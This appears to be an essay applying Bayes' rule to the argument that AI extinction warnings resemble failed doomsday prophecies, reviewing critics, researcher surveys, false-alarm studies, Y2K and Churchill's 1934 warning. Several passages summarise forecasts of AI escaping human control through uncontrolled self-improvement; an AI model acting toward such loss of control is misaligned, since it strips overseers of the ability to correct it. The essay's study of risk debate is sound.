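# Apocalyptic Resemblance as Bayesian Evidence About AI Risk

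## The argument from resemblance and how Bayes' rule weighs it

A warning of AI catastrophe is a public claim that artificial intelligence may kill most or all people, or permanently end human control over the future, unless the way companies develop it changes. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, points out that such warnings have circulated for years, notably since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose title is the usual word for an AI far more capable than any human. The warnings reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and posted that the people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

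Many people who dismiss warnings about AI rely on the argument from resemblance. They point out that prophets have announced the end of the world for centuries in a recognisable style, and the world has not ended. Because the AI warnings share that style, they argue, the warnings deserve less belief than they would if they sounded different. The argument treats a warning's style as evidence about whether the danger is real. The strength of that evidence depends on how often true warnings have the style and how often false ones do, where a warning is true if its hazard proved real and false if it did not. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines these two frequencies with what one believed beforehand.

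### What the critics argue

Ben Recht makes the argument from resemblance in *The Doom Franchise* (2026), a post written for a graduate seminar on forecasting. Recht describes the people around San Francisco who expect a machine god to kill humanity as a "millenarian death cult". Millenarian movements expect a violent end to the present order and a perfect order after it. Recht argues that they form when people overwhelmed by social anxieties band together and interpret their current troubles as signs of the end. The AI version adds scientific computation, as did the population alarm of the 1970s. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted that the world would run out of food in that decade, and *The Limits to Growth* supplied charts from World3, a computer simulation. In those forecasts an exponential curve led to disaster, and Recht sees the same reasoning in current forecasts about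 machine intelligence.

Newspapers ran shorter versions of the argument from resemblance all autumn. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026), a column of 26 October, calls the end of the world one of "humanity's oldest catch cries", arguing that "dire predictions have accompanied every so-called dangerous advance". Il Post's *La fine del mondo, prima delle AI* (2026), published in Italy a month earlier, jokes that AI is not the first technology to stir apocalyptic fears and that we should hope it is not the last.

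The critics disagree about which past failures matter. M. F. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, cites Archbishop Wulfstan of York, who preached in 1014 that the world was nearing its end while a Viking army moved freely through England. This is an awkward example, because the Viking threat was real and had already driven out the king. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, prefers secular prophets. He cites the statesmen who expected chemical weapons to wipe out European civilisation in the next war, and Hans Morgenthau, who in 1979 thought a nuclear world war was coming and could not be prevented.

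Critics also make other complaints alongside the argument from resemblance, and these should be considered separately. *AI alarmism is all too human* (2026), by the priest and columnist George Pitcher, objects partly that the alarm is "eschatological hysteria", which is an argument from resemblance, and partly that scare stories bring in investment, which is a claim about motive. Ball's other essay of the autumn, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, which would count against the forecasters even if they didn't use apocalyptic language.

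Recht's last point weakens the parallel with Ehrlich. Recht calls scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of runaway AI, "design documents, not forecasts", because their writers draw on conversations with engineers and speeches by executives whose companies command trillions of dollars. Nobody in the 1970s was spending trillions to cause the famine Ehrlich predicted. If rich companies mean to build what a forecast describes, the forecast becomes more likely to come true, at least the part about the machines. Recht seems to accept this, and concludes that people should be scared of what the technologists want.

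Ruby Thelot (2026) argues in *The AI Apocalypse* that the resemblance between AI warnings and older apocalyptic predictions makes the warnings "of less concern" for policy and more interesting as an expression of old anxieties. A more careful form of the argument compares AI warnings with those of evangelical Christians and climate scientists. Every prediction that the world would end before today was wrong, so anyone who makes a new one should explain how it differs from the old ones and why that difference makes it credible. Climate scientists can do this because they have made checkable predictions that came out right and because they describe a process already under way. The argument holds that AI researchers have no such explanation, since they have a history of promising too much and predict a sudden break with the past.

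AI's history of promising too much has become a less convincing reason for doubt. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* reports the latest results from the largest series of surveys of AI researchers. But the careful form of the argument from resemblance, unlike the newspaper versions, has the merit of leaving open how much to discount AI warnings. A person can be 95% sure that the parallel with religious prophecy exists and that it should make AI warnings less credible, and still have no idea how much less.

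### Four features that two people could code alike

Putting a number on a resemblance requires first defining it. Thelot starts with scholarship on religion, citing the historian Frederic Baumgartner, who defines millennialism as the belief in a coming transformation of society after which everything will be different. Following a handbook of new religious movements, Thelot reserves "millenarianism" for the more destructive kind. Thelot then finds six steps in most millenarian stories: the world is in a soiled state; a prophecy raises the alarm and calls on listeners to prepare; a tribulation separates the worthy from the unworthy; humanity's survival is in doubt; a higher power intervenes or people make a late discovery that saves them; and utopia follows.

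The four features below are drawn from the parts of this pattern that a secular warning could also have. Urgency and the call to act come from the prophecy, and the small group of the alarmed is a secular version of the worthy few. Imminence comes from the habit of naming dates, of which Thelot mentions a catalogue with more than 200 entries. The list omits the soiled world and the utopia because a warning about a drug or a dam would include neither, and a coder would rarely find them outside religion.

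Dropping them also avoids a weakness in Thelot's comparison. When Thelot fits the six steps to AI, the flawed human condition, the promise of release from the body and the digital paradise come mainly from AI's enthusiasts, while the fear of extinction comes from its critics. A story assembled from two opposed camps will fit the template better than either camp's own story does. (Some people do hold both halves. The open letter of July 2026 discussed below begins with a dramatically better future before it turns to the risk.)

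*Imminence* is present when a warning places the harm, or the point after which nobody can prevent it, within ten years of publication. If there is no date, words like "soon" or "close at hand" count. A probability for a period of ten years or less also counts.

A warning shows *urgency* when the warner claims that waiting will make the harm much harder or impossible to prevent. Urgency and imminence can occur separately. An engineer who says that a flood will come in sixty years, but that the wall must go up now to be ready in time, shows urgency without imminence. Morgenthau shows no urgency, since he wrote "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it".

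The feature *small group of the alarmed* is present when, at the time of the warning, fewer than one in ten experts on the subject think the harm has at least a 10% chance of happening. Older cases rarely have a survey of experts. Without one, the coder marks the feature as present unless a scientific academy, a professional body or a government agency had backed the warning. The coder does not consider public opinion.

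A warner makes a *call to act* when they ask an identifiable audience to do something, or stop doing it, beyond believing the warning. Telling people to repent counts, as does requesting a ban on a pesticide, but lamenting where things are heading does not.

The ten-year and one-in-ten cutoffs are conventions. Other cutoffs would be defensible and would change some codings, but applying the same cutoffs to true and false warnings distorts the results less than judging each case with its outcome in mind.

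### Coding the AI warnings of 2025 and 2026

Predictions of imminent AI catastrophe are easy to find. Coxon's post, which had 24.1 million views by the time Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it, said the end could come within about four years. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), backed Coxon with a personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Paul Christiano, another well-known alignment researcher, saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Tom Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. By November, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave "maybe 20%" to AI killing, enslaving or gravely disrupting the lives of ordinary people within a year, as quoted by Alex Wennerberg (2026)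 in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*.

Several of these convey urgency, usually through a point of no return. Christiano's word "irreversible" implies one. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects an AI able to do a laboratory researcher's job in 2027, and fears that it could then improve itself in a loop that nobody controls. On that view, people have to act before the loop starts.

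Calls to act are common too. Late in 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter, employees of the leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort on tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

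That letter shows that tone is a poor guide to these features. Its signers write that AI companies "could be close" to automating their own research and that progress might then outrun human control. They give no date for losing control and don't say that delay would rule out the remedy. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the request as one for tools to slow AI down if necessary. On a strict reading, the letter has only the call to act. The protest group Stop AI is at the other extreme of tone. Wennerberg reports that its posters read "AI will kill us all". This slogan scores zero because it has no date, deadline or request.

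Showing that only a small group is alarmed requires evidence from outside the warnings. Wennerberg believes this is true of AI risk, because few ordinary people outside a small "rationalist-adjacent" community take the doomsayers very seriously, and a question about them drew laughter at a book talk. But the definition concerns experts, not ordinary people. In 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) reports that most were academics without a company affiliation, that over half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and that 72% wanted more priority for AI safety research.

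Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, but that bias would have to be enormous to raise the share from under a tenth to over half. Half of the 1,580 respondents is 790 people. For them to make up less than a tenth of the researchers approached, AI Impacts would have had to approach more than 7,900, and everyone who didn't answer would have to put the risk below 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an earlier round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, also gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The median answer in that round was 5%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Opinion in the field therefore varies widely, and the typical researcher is much less worried than Hubinger.

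The letter adds less than its number of signatures suggests. Its page lists 1,171 employees, Nolan counted more than 1,200 on 29 July, and Simon Willison (2026) gave 1,324 a few days later. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatures show that the worry reaches the top of the industry, but not what share of the workforce has it. People who would never sign Coxon's post could also sign this letter.

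Later evidence concerns the speed of AI development more than extinction. Tim Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) takes its figure from an AP-NORC poll in which jobs were a leading concern, and people can want AI to slow down because they fear losing income rather than because they fear extinction.

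So the belief that AI poses a serious risk of extinction at some time is not confined to a small group. The survey question that Alexander quotes sets no date, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of the belief that extinction may happen within a year, or by 2030. Shlegeris and Coxon may well belong to a small group on that point, even though most of their colleagues share the broader fear. A critic who cites the small group as a point of resemblance has to say which claim they are attacking.

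### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is simplest when beliefs are stated as odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% probability means odds of 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, so odds of 1 to 9 give a probability of 1/10.

Write T for "the warning is true" and F for "the warning has the apocalyptic features". P(F | T) is the probability of finding the features in a warning, given that it is true. The rule is then

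P(T | F) / P(not T | F) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(F | T) / P(F | not T)]

The odds after hearing the evidence equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the odds before counting this evidence. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 favours the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. This rule follows from the usual form of the theorem, which gives the probability of the claim T given the evidence F, P(T | F), as P(F | T) × P(T) / P(F), and gives P(not T | F) in the same way with "not T" in place of T. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(F) and leaves the odds form.

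Suppose a warning has a 10% prior probability of being true, and the features appear in 60% of true warnings and 90% of false ones. These numbers are invented, and real ones would have to come from a study of past warnings. The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.90, or 2/3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 2/3 gives posterior odds of 2/27, which is a probability of 2/29, or about 6.9%.

The same sum is easier to see with a thousand imaginary warnings.

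| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the features | 60 | 810 | 870 |
| Without them | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 870 warnings that sound apocalyptic, 60 are true, which is again 6.9%. Nine in ten false warnings have the apocalyptic features, yet finding these features in a warning lowers the estimated chance that it is true by only about three percentage points. Many people would find this drop surprisingly small. It is small because most warnings in this imaginary world sound apocalyptic, including most of the true ones. A calm warning would be more informative, since 40 of the 130 warnings without the features are true, or 31%.

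If the features also appear in 90% of true warnings, the likelihood ratio is 1. Of the thousand warnings, 90 true ones and 810 false ones sound apocalyptic, so the probability that an apocalyptic-sounding warning is true is 90 out of 900, or 10%, the same as the initial estimate. The result is the same if the rate is 99% in both groups, or 5%. A feature that is equally common among true and false warnings is not evidence either way, however many false prophets displayed it.

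The main gap in the argument, as critics usually present it, is the lack of an estimate for P(F | T), the numerator of the ratio. A list of failed prophecies that sound alike helps estimate only the denominator, P(F | not T), however many examples it includes between Wulfstan and Ehrlich. Estimating the numerator requires warnings that proved right. Recht comes close to supplying one by conceding that the language of AI doom is not far from that of climate activism, a cause with which Recht has more sympathy. If people who were right about global warming also spoke of exponentials and disaster, that language does little to identify the people who were wrong.

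Bayes' rule also shows how rare the features would have to be in true warnings to justify dismissing a warning outright. Lowering the probability that a warning is true from 10% to 1% means moving the odds from 1/9 to 1/99, which requires a likelihood ratio of 1/11. If 90% of false warnings have the features, only about 8% of true ones could have them, so nearly everyone who was right about a serious danger would have had to warn of it without urgency.

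Mueller notes that today's alarmists hedge more than Morgenthau did. They give a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, so if humanity is still here in ten years they can announce that they were 90% right. Survival has a probability of 0.9 if the risk is 10% and about 1 if the risk is practically nil, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9. Someone who began undecided between the two claims would end at about 47% for the alarmists' figure. Survival would refute a forecast that catastrophe was certain, but Mueller is right that it would be very weak evidence against a forecast of 10%. Even so, it would count against the alarmists rather than vindicate them.

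The 10% prior still needs an explanation. Such a number often comes from a base rate, the share of past cases in which the event happened. In the table, 100 of 1,000 warnings were true, so the base rate is 10%. The set of past cases one counts is called the reference class, and the critics do not agree on it. Recht's would be computer forecasts of doom, and the Irish Times columnist's would be fears about new technology. Thelot's catalogue contains dated predictions of the end of the world, and no reader could find a success in a catalogue of that kind, because a success would have left nobody alive to read it. The choice of reference class can easily matter more than the likelihood ratio.

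It also lets a critic count the same evidence twice. If the critic takes apocalyptic-sounding warnings as the reference class, the base rate in the table is 60 out of 870, or 6.9%, which already accounts for how the warning sounds. If the critic then applies the ratio of 2/3 again because this warning sounds apocalyptic, the estimate falls to 4.7% without any new evidence.

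## Collecting past warnings and deciding which were false

Estimating the base rate and the likelihood ratio requires a collection of past warnings scored as true or false. Critics of AI warnings mostly list warnings that failed, while people who take AI warnings seriously list experts nobody listened to. A few researchers, mainly in public health, have sorted cases more systematically, and their results depend heavily on what they counted as a false alarm.

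### Why a list of failures gives no rate

Weather agencies calculate a false alarm ratio, which is the number of warnings that no event followed, divided by the total number of warnings. They can do this because they have a record of every warning they issued. A critic who lists failed prophecies has only some of the false warnings and no count of all warnings, so the critic can't calculate this ratio.

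Scott Alexander's *Desperately Trying to Fathom the Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticizes a simple version of this mistake, the argument that AI will be safe because people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be safe. Alexander replies that people have also worried about things that did happen. One false alarm shows only that worries can be wrong, which everybody already knew.

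The strength of a false warning as evidence depends on how the critic found it. Suppose a reader is unsure whether 90% of past warnings were false or only 50%. Someone who sets out to find false warnings will succeed in either case, so finding one, or even ten, is about equally probable on both views and gives a likelihood ratio of about 1. If they drew one warning at random from a complete list and it turned out to be false, the ratio would be 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, in favour of the higher figure. Ten random draws that all turned out false would give a ratio of 1.8^10, or about 357, which is close to conclusive.

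Alexander also considers a more charitable reading, in which the coffee story is meant to remind people of other panics they know about, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. But people can just as easily remember tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, which the public worried about too little. To use the reminder as a rule of thumb, a critic would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander doubts anyone has done this and suspects it may be impossible.

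The task is slightly easier than Alexander makes it sound, because the comparison needs only the cases in which somebody gave a warning, whether or not anyone listened. A danger that nobody warned about provides no evidence about how reliable warnings are.

People who worry about AI pick their examples too. Alexander admits he liked the computer scientist Stuart Russell's story that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. That story has the same form as the one about coffee. Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy's book *Warnings* collects cases of experts who were right but were ignored. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2018) thought Clarke and Eddy were good at choosing which warnings to investigate, but wasn't convinced they had explained how they chose. Without that explanation, nobody can use their cases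 to estimate how often warnings prove right.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The most thorough check of a list of supposed false alarms comes from a dispute about the precautionary principle, which holds that regulators should act against a suspected danger before proof is complete. Critics say it leads governments to regulate dangers that do not exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for cases of this in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. In 2013 the European Environment Agency published a longer account, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. The agency had reason to want one, because the editors of its earlier volume on warnings that governments had ignored had invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable.

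The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "false positives", "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms". They also followed up references, searched websites, and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive. Most came from a handful of books by people who thought such scares were common.

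They then counted a warning as false if regulators had suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. The phrase comes from a scale that climate scientists use, on which it means 67% to 95%. For evidence, they relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national agencies and academies, and on journal articles only where neither had reported. The table shows how they classified the 88 cases.

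| Category | Cases | Reason for the category | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | Acid rain, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Hazard or exposure uncertain, or evidence disputed | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Somebody raised an alarm but regulators did not act | Coffee and pancreatic cancer, the MMR vaccine and autism |
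| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics looked at one danger and missed another | Nuclear power, hair dyes and cancer |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Acting against one risk could create another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Both parts of the definition met | Saccharin, food irradiation |

Only four cases remained. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided to have extra corn planted because it expected Southern corn leaf blight to destroy much of the harvest for a second year. The blight came back but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed. In 1976 the United States vaccinated people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In 1977 it required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, which gave rats bladder cancer through a mechanism that appears not to matter in humans. The last case is the US Food and Drug Administration's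 reluctance to approve food irradiation, which kills germs and pests. Hansen and Tickner call this a false positive only for consumer health, since they could not rule out risks to the workers who operate the equipment.

From these results they conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", which are dangers that regulators failed to act on. The 88 cases cannot support that comparison, because they searched for alleged false positives and made no matching count of false negatives. The figure of 4 out of 88 also doesn't mean that about 5% of precautionary regulations are mistaken, because the 88 are all alleged false positives, and nobody counted the regulations that drew no such allegation.

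The study is better evidence about the accuracy of the critics' lists. If the scoring is right, almost a third of the cases they listed as false alarms were real dangers, including ozone depletion and global warming. Anyone who collects examples from books of failed predictions will therefore include some predictions that were correct.

Louis Anthony Cox's *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) disputes the scoring. Cox thinks testing the precautionary principle against past cases is an excellent idea, but objects that the criteria label many uncertain risks as real when nobody has demonstrated any harm. Cox argues that the researchers sometimes treated a statistical association between an exposure and a disease as a proven cause. In other cases, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. They counted the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence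 that dioxin was a real danger. They also gave weight to the lack of any known safe level of exposure, and to the fact that a company had contaminated its own product. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which would explain why so few false positives turned up.

The full list gives Cox some support. It classes monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe. Other entries are doubtful in the opposite direction. For example, the list classes mad cow disease and its human form as undecided, although the human form has killed more than 170 people in Britain. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, and say that they made their method transparent so that others could repeat it. Cox's objection is serious enough to make the figure of 28 unreliable. It does less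 to weaken the broader finding that many alleged false alarms are not clearly false, because the 32 undecided cases would remain even if every case classed as a real risk were in doubt.

### Warnings that regulators never acted on

The definition causes a bigger problem for the argument from resemblance than the scoring does, because Hansen and colleagues counted regulations and the argument is about warnings. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no such link, and most of Wakefield's co-authors later withdrew their support for the paper's interpretation. Meanwhile, many British parents had refused the vaccine. Health agencies never restricted it, so the case counts as an "unregulated alarm" rather than a false positive, even though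 the warning was plainly false.

The share of false alarms depends heavily on how such cases are classified. Of the 28 real risks and four false positives, 12.5% were false. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false raises the share to 15 out of 43, or 35%. That is too high, because those 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that doctors linked to serious infections. The right figure for this list probably lies in between, and it would still describe only the cases that critics had chosen to complain about.

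Allan Mazur of Syracuse University started from warnings instead, in his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, which J. W. Anderson reviewed in the magazine *Resources*. Mazur took 31 public controversies, dating from 1948 to 1971, from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless. Their age helped, because scientists had since changed their minds about many of them. Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, so 42% were false. Even if the 31 were a random sample, a sample this small would be compatible with a true share of false warnings anywhere from about 26% to 59%. The sample was not quite random, because Lawless recorded only warnings that had become public controversies.

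Mazur also compared warnings that journalists or their sources had worked unusually hard to publicise with warnings that got routine coverage. The hyped ones were "no more or less likely to be valid". Hype is not one of the four apocalyptic features, and these warnings were about health hazards rather than the end of the world. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that hyped warnings are more likely to be false.

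### Harm that people may have averted

A warning can look false because people acted on it and prevented the harm. The standard example is Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Programmers had written years with two digits to save storage, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Some people expected severe economic damage and others expected "The End of The World As We Know It". Organisations around the world spent as much as $500 billion on preparations, and very little went wrong. According to Newser, experts still disagree about whether the repairs averted a disaster or the panic was pointless.

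The economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. His best evidence comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. A British task force advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany around the new year. Yet Italy had no serious failures, and neither did the many small firms and schools that had not prepared. Quiggin's second argument uses a prediction by Gartner, a consultancy, that 35% of the failures would come during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system failed in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs. This argument is weaker, because many organisations had already repaired their systems by then.

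The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reached the opposite verdict. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), it judged that the threat was real and that the American effort, at about $100 billion, was justified. It listed hundreds of faults, including late Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies and a degraded spy satellite system. The committee found the calm abroad "somewhat surprising". It suggested that other countries had done more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised, using tools and experience from countries that had started early. It also suggested that multinational companies had fixed their own systems everywhere. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that large corporations in Italy and Spain had worked on the problem, though their governments said little about it publicly.

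Quiggin answers part of this well. The warnings had described a problem that required checking vast numbers of individual devices. If Italy could borrow a solution at the last minute, the actual problem was different, and other countries could have waited too.

Much of the disagreement about Y2K goes away once we separate two claims that people made about it. One was that faulty chips inside lifts, power stations and other equipment would fail together and bring down essential services. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2% to 3% of such chips would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The test results don't depend on how much anyone spent on repairs, and they show that this claim, the more apocalyptic of the two, was false.

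The other claim was that date errors would disrupt payments, payrolls and records. Such faults certainly existed. Someone who had worked on the repairs wrote in the Gulf Times that 10% of Visa's card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. Quiggin thinks most organisations could have fixed such faults as they appeared. Nobody can now find out how bad the disruption would have been, so this claim belongs with the averted cases, not the true or false ones.

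Quiggin also notes that anyone who recommended a full repair programme was safe from blame, because if nothing went wrong they could always credit the repairs. People who issue a warning therefore need better evidence than the absence of harm to show they were right. That evidence could be damage that researchers measured before the remedy took effect, such as the thinning of the ozone layer, or harm in places that took no precautions.

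Excluding averted cases is fair to both parties, but it can distort the likelihood ratio. Urgent calls for action are presumably more likely to be acted on, so the excluded warnings will tend to be the apocalyptic ones. In the earlier Bayes' rule example of a thousand imaginary warnings, 60 of the 100 true warnings and 810 of the 900 false ones had the apocalyptic features. If half of all warnings with the features became averted cases, but only a tenth of those without them, excluding these cases would leave 30 apocalyptic warnings among 66 true ones (45%) and 405 among 486 false ones (83%). The likelihood ratio would fall from 0.67 to 0.55, making the features look like stronger evidence against a warning than they are.

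### Undecided cases

The largest group in the 88-case study is warnings that nobody could yet settle. Hansen and Tickner explain that critics had often mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. For example, most reviews had concluded that mobile phones were probably harmless over less than ten years of use, but some cancers take longer to develop, and few studies had followed people for long enough. Proving safety is hard in general. At the time, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

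How long to wait before counting an undecided warning as false depends on the hazard. A prediction about next winter's flu takes a few months to settle, but one about a slow cancer can take a generation, which is why Mazur preferred old cases. The AI warnings of 2025 and 2026 are also undecided, including Coxon's, whose date has not arrived.

Hansen and colleagues required high confidence to call a risk unreal but, according to Cox, much less to call one real. Requiring the same confidence for both would be fairer. It would move some warnings from true to undecided and leave fewer to compare, but the remaining classifications would be more reliable.

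### Warnings that were partly right

In *The Doomers Were Right* (October 2025), the blogger algon33 went through the usual list of foolish fears and checked what had happened. Critics said television would destroy people's ability to read, and by algon33's account, television and the internet did reduce the ability to read complex works. Looms did put textile workers out of work. Socrates feared that books would weaken memory, and educated people did stop learning epic poems by heart. Coffee is also a poor example of a groundless fear, because rulers worried that coffee houses would breed revolution. Alexander notes that people who met in them helped bring about the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution.

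These examples show that a critic can easily mark a warning as false because the world now seems better on the whole. But a warning can be right about the harm a change would do even if the change was worth making, and Algon33 thinks most of these changes were worth making.

But the essay concedes that the doomers "were not wholly correct". The people who warned about coffee houses would have been right if they had predicted only that rebels would meet there, but they predicted the destruction of society, and society survived. If we ignore the size of the predicted harm, almost every warning counts as true, because most large changes hurt somebody.

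A reader replied that the essay had the same fault as the lists it criticised. It picked warnings that came true, and one could just as well pick the recent prediction of the Rapture or the fear that *Dungeons & Dragons* would turn children into satanists. The reader added that sceptics claim people overestimate the threat from new things, not that new things never do harm, and that only an unbiased sample could test this claim. The reply is right. Another reader observed that the essay's cases are about moral or social decline, while AI warnings are about mass death, so even an unbiased sample of the first kind might be weak evidence about the second.

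A scorer can handle partly correct warnings by deciding in advance how far the actual harm can fall short of the predicted harm. A reasonable rule is to count a warning as correct if the harm reached at least one-tenth of the predicted scale. This is generous to warners, who often get the details wrong, but a warning that the social order will collapse does not count as correct just because some people lost their jobs.

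### Warnings that state a probability

Many AI warnings give a probability instead of a flat prediction. Brenda Mackie of University College London's Warning Research Centre defines a false alarm as an event that does not occur when somebody has issued a warning. By that definition, anyone who warns of a 10% risk will usually have raised a false alarm, even if 10% was exactly right. Yet Mackie (2023), in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, also argues that a properly constructed warning does not become false when the harm fails to arrive, just as buying fire insurance is not a mistake if the house never burns. The definition suits a weather agency tracking its performance over hundreds of storms, but the insurance comparison is more useful for judging a single warning of a rare event.

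A group of such warnings can be tested, but the group has to be large. Suppose that ten people warn of ten unrelated dangers, and that each danger really has a 10% chance of happening. Each has a 90% chance of not happening, so the chance that none of them happens is

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 (ten times) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If ten warnings each concern an independent danger with a 10% chance of happening, there is about a 35% chance that none of the dangers happens. A critic could then point out that none of the ten warnings came true, even though the people who gave them had made no mistake. With 20 warnings, the chance that none comes true is still 12%, and it takes 29 to bring it below 5%. If each danger had a 1% chance, it would take 299.

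Ten failed warnings in a row still count against the warners. A sceptic who puts each danger at 1% would see about a 90% chance that all ten come to nothing, so the likelihood ratio for the warners' view over the sceptic's is 0.35/0.90, or 0.39. Someone who at first thought the two views equally likely would end up giving the warners' view a probability of about 28%.

All this assumes the dangers are independent. Ten researchers who each give AI catastrophe a 10% chance have stated ten opinions about one event, so a scorer should count dangers rather than the people who warn of them.

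### A rule for scoring

To handle these difficulties, a scorer can judge any past warning by the main harm that the warner named. If the warning combines a modest claim with an extreme one, as the Y2K warnings did, the scorer treats each claim as a separate warning.

A warning counts as true if the best later reviews give at least two-thirds confidence that the hazard was real. The hazard must have caused serious harm of the kind the warner named, or measurements must show that it would have done so without a remedy. If the warner predicted how large the harm would be, it must be at least a tenth of that size. Harm that came later than predicted still counts, because the aim is to find out whether the danger was real.

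A warning counts as false if the same reviews support at least two-thirds confidence that the hazard did not exist or was less than a tenth of the stated scale. The warning of a link between MMR and autism is false under this rule, as are the warnings about saccharin, corn blight and Y2K chips. An unconditional prediction also counts as false if its date passes without the harm and nobody had done much to prevent it.

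A warning counts as averted if people took large-scale action, the harm did not happen, and nothing besides the harm's absence shows whether it would have happened without that action. All remaining warnings count as undecided, including those whose date has not yet passed and those that gave a modest probability to an event that did not happen but may have been a real risk.

The likelihood ratio uses only the true and false warnings. To test how much the averted cases matter, one can count them all as true, then all as false, and compare the resulting ratios. The scorer should decide each warning's outcome before coding its four features, preferably without seeing the original wording, because someone who already thinks prophets of doom are always wrong will be quicker to mark a warning false if it sounds like prophecy.

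## How apocalyptic the true warnings sounded

The eight warnings below all count as true under the scoring rule. They concern war, floods, finance, industrial chemicals, a volcano and a virus, and they give a rough estimate of how often true warnings sound apocalyptic.

The coding uses one dated statement or short episode for each warner, because someone who warns for years will use many tones, and a coder who could choose freely would tend to pick the most alarming. The outcomes are famous, though, so any coder will already know them when judging the wording.

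### Warnings of a danger close at hand

On 28 November 1934 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the House of Commons that Germany was building an air force in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. Hansard (1934), the official record of the debate, shows that he hedged a good deal. He promised to be "specially careful not to exaggerate" and said he thought war was neither imminent nor inevitable. But he warned that unless Britain began at once to make itself secure, "it will soon be beyond our power to do so". He expected the German air force to be at least as strong as Britain's within a year and nearly twice as strong in 1937. He thought a week or ten days of heavy bombing would kill or maim 30,000 to 40,000 people in London. He asked Parliament to keep a stronger air force than Germany's for the next ten years.

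This speech has urgency and a call to act. It also has imminence, because the definition covers both the harm and the point after which nobody can prevent it.

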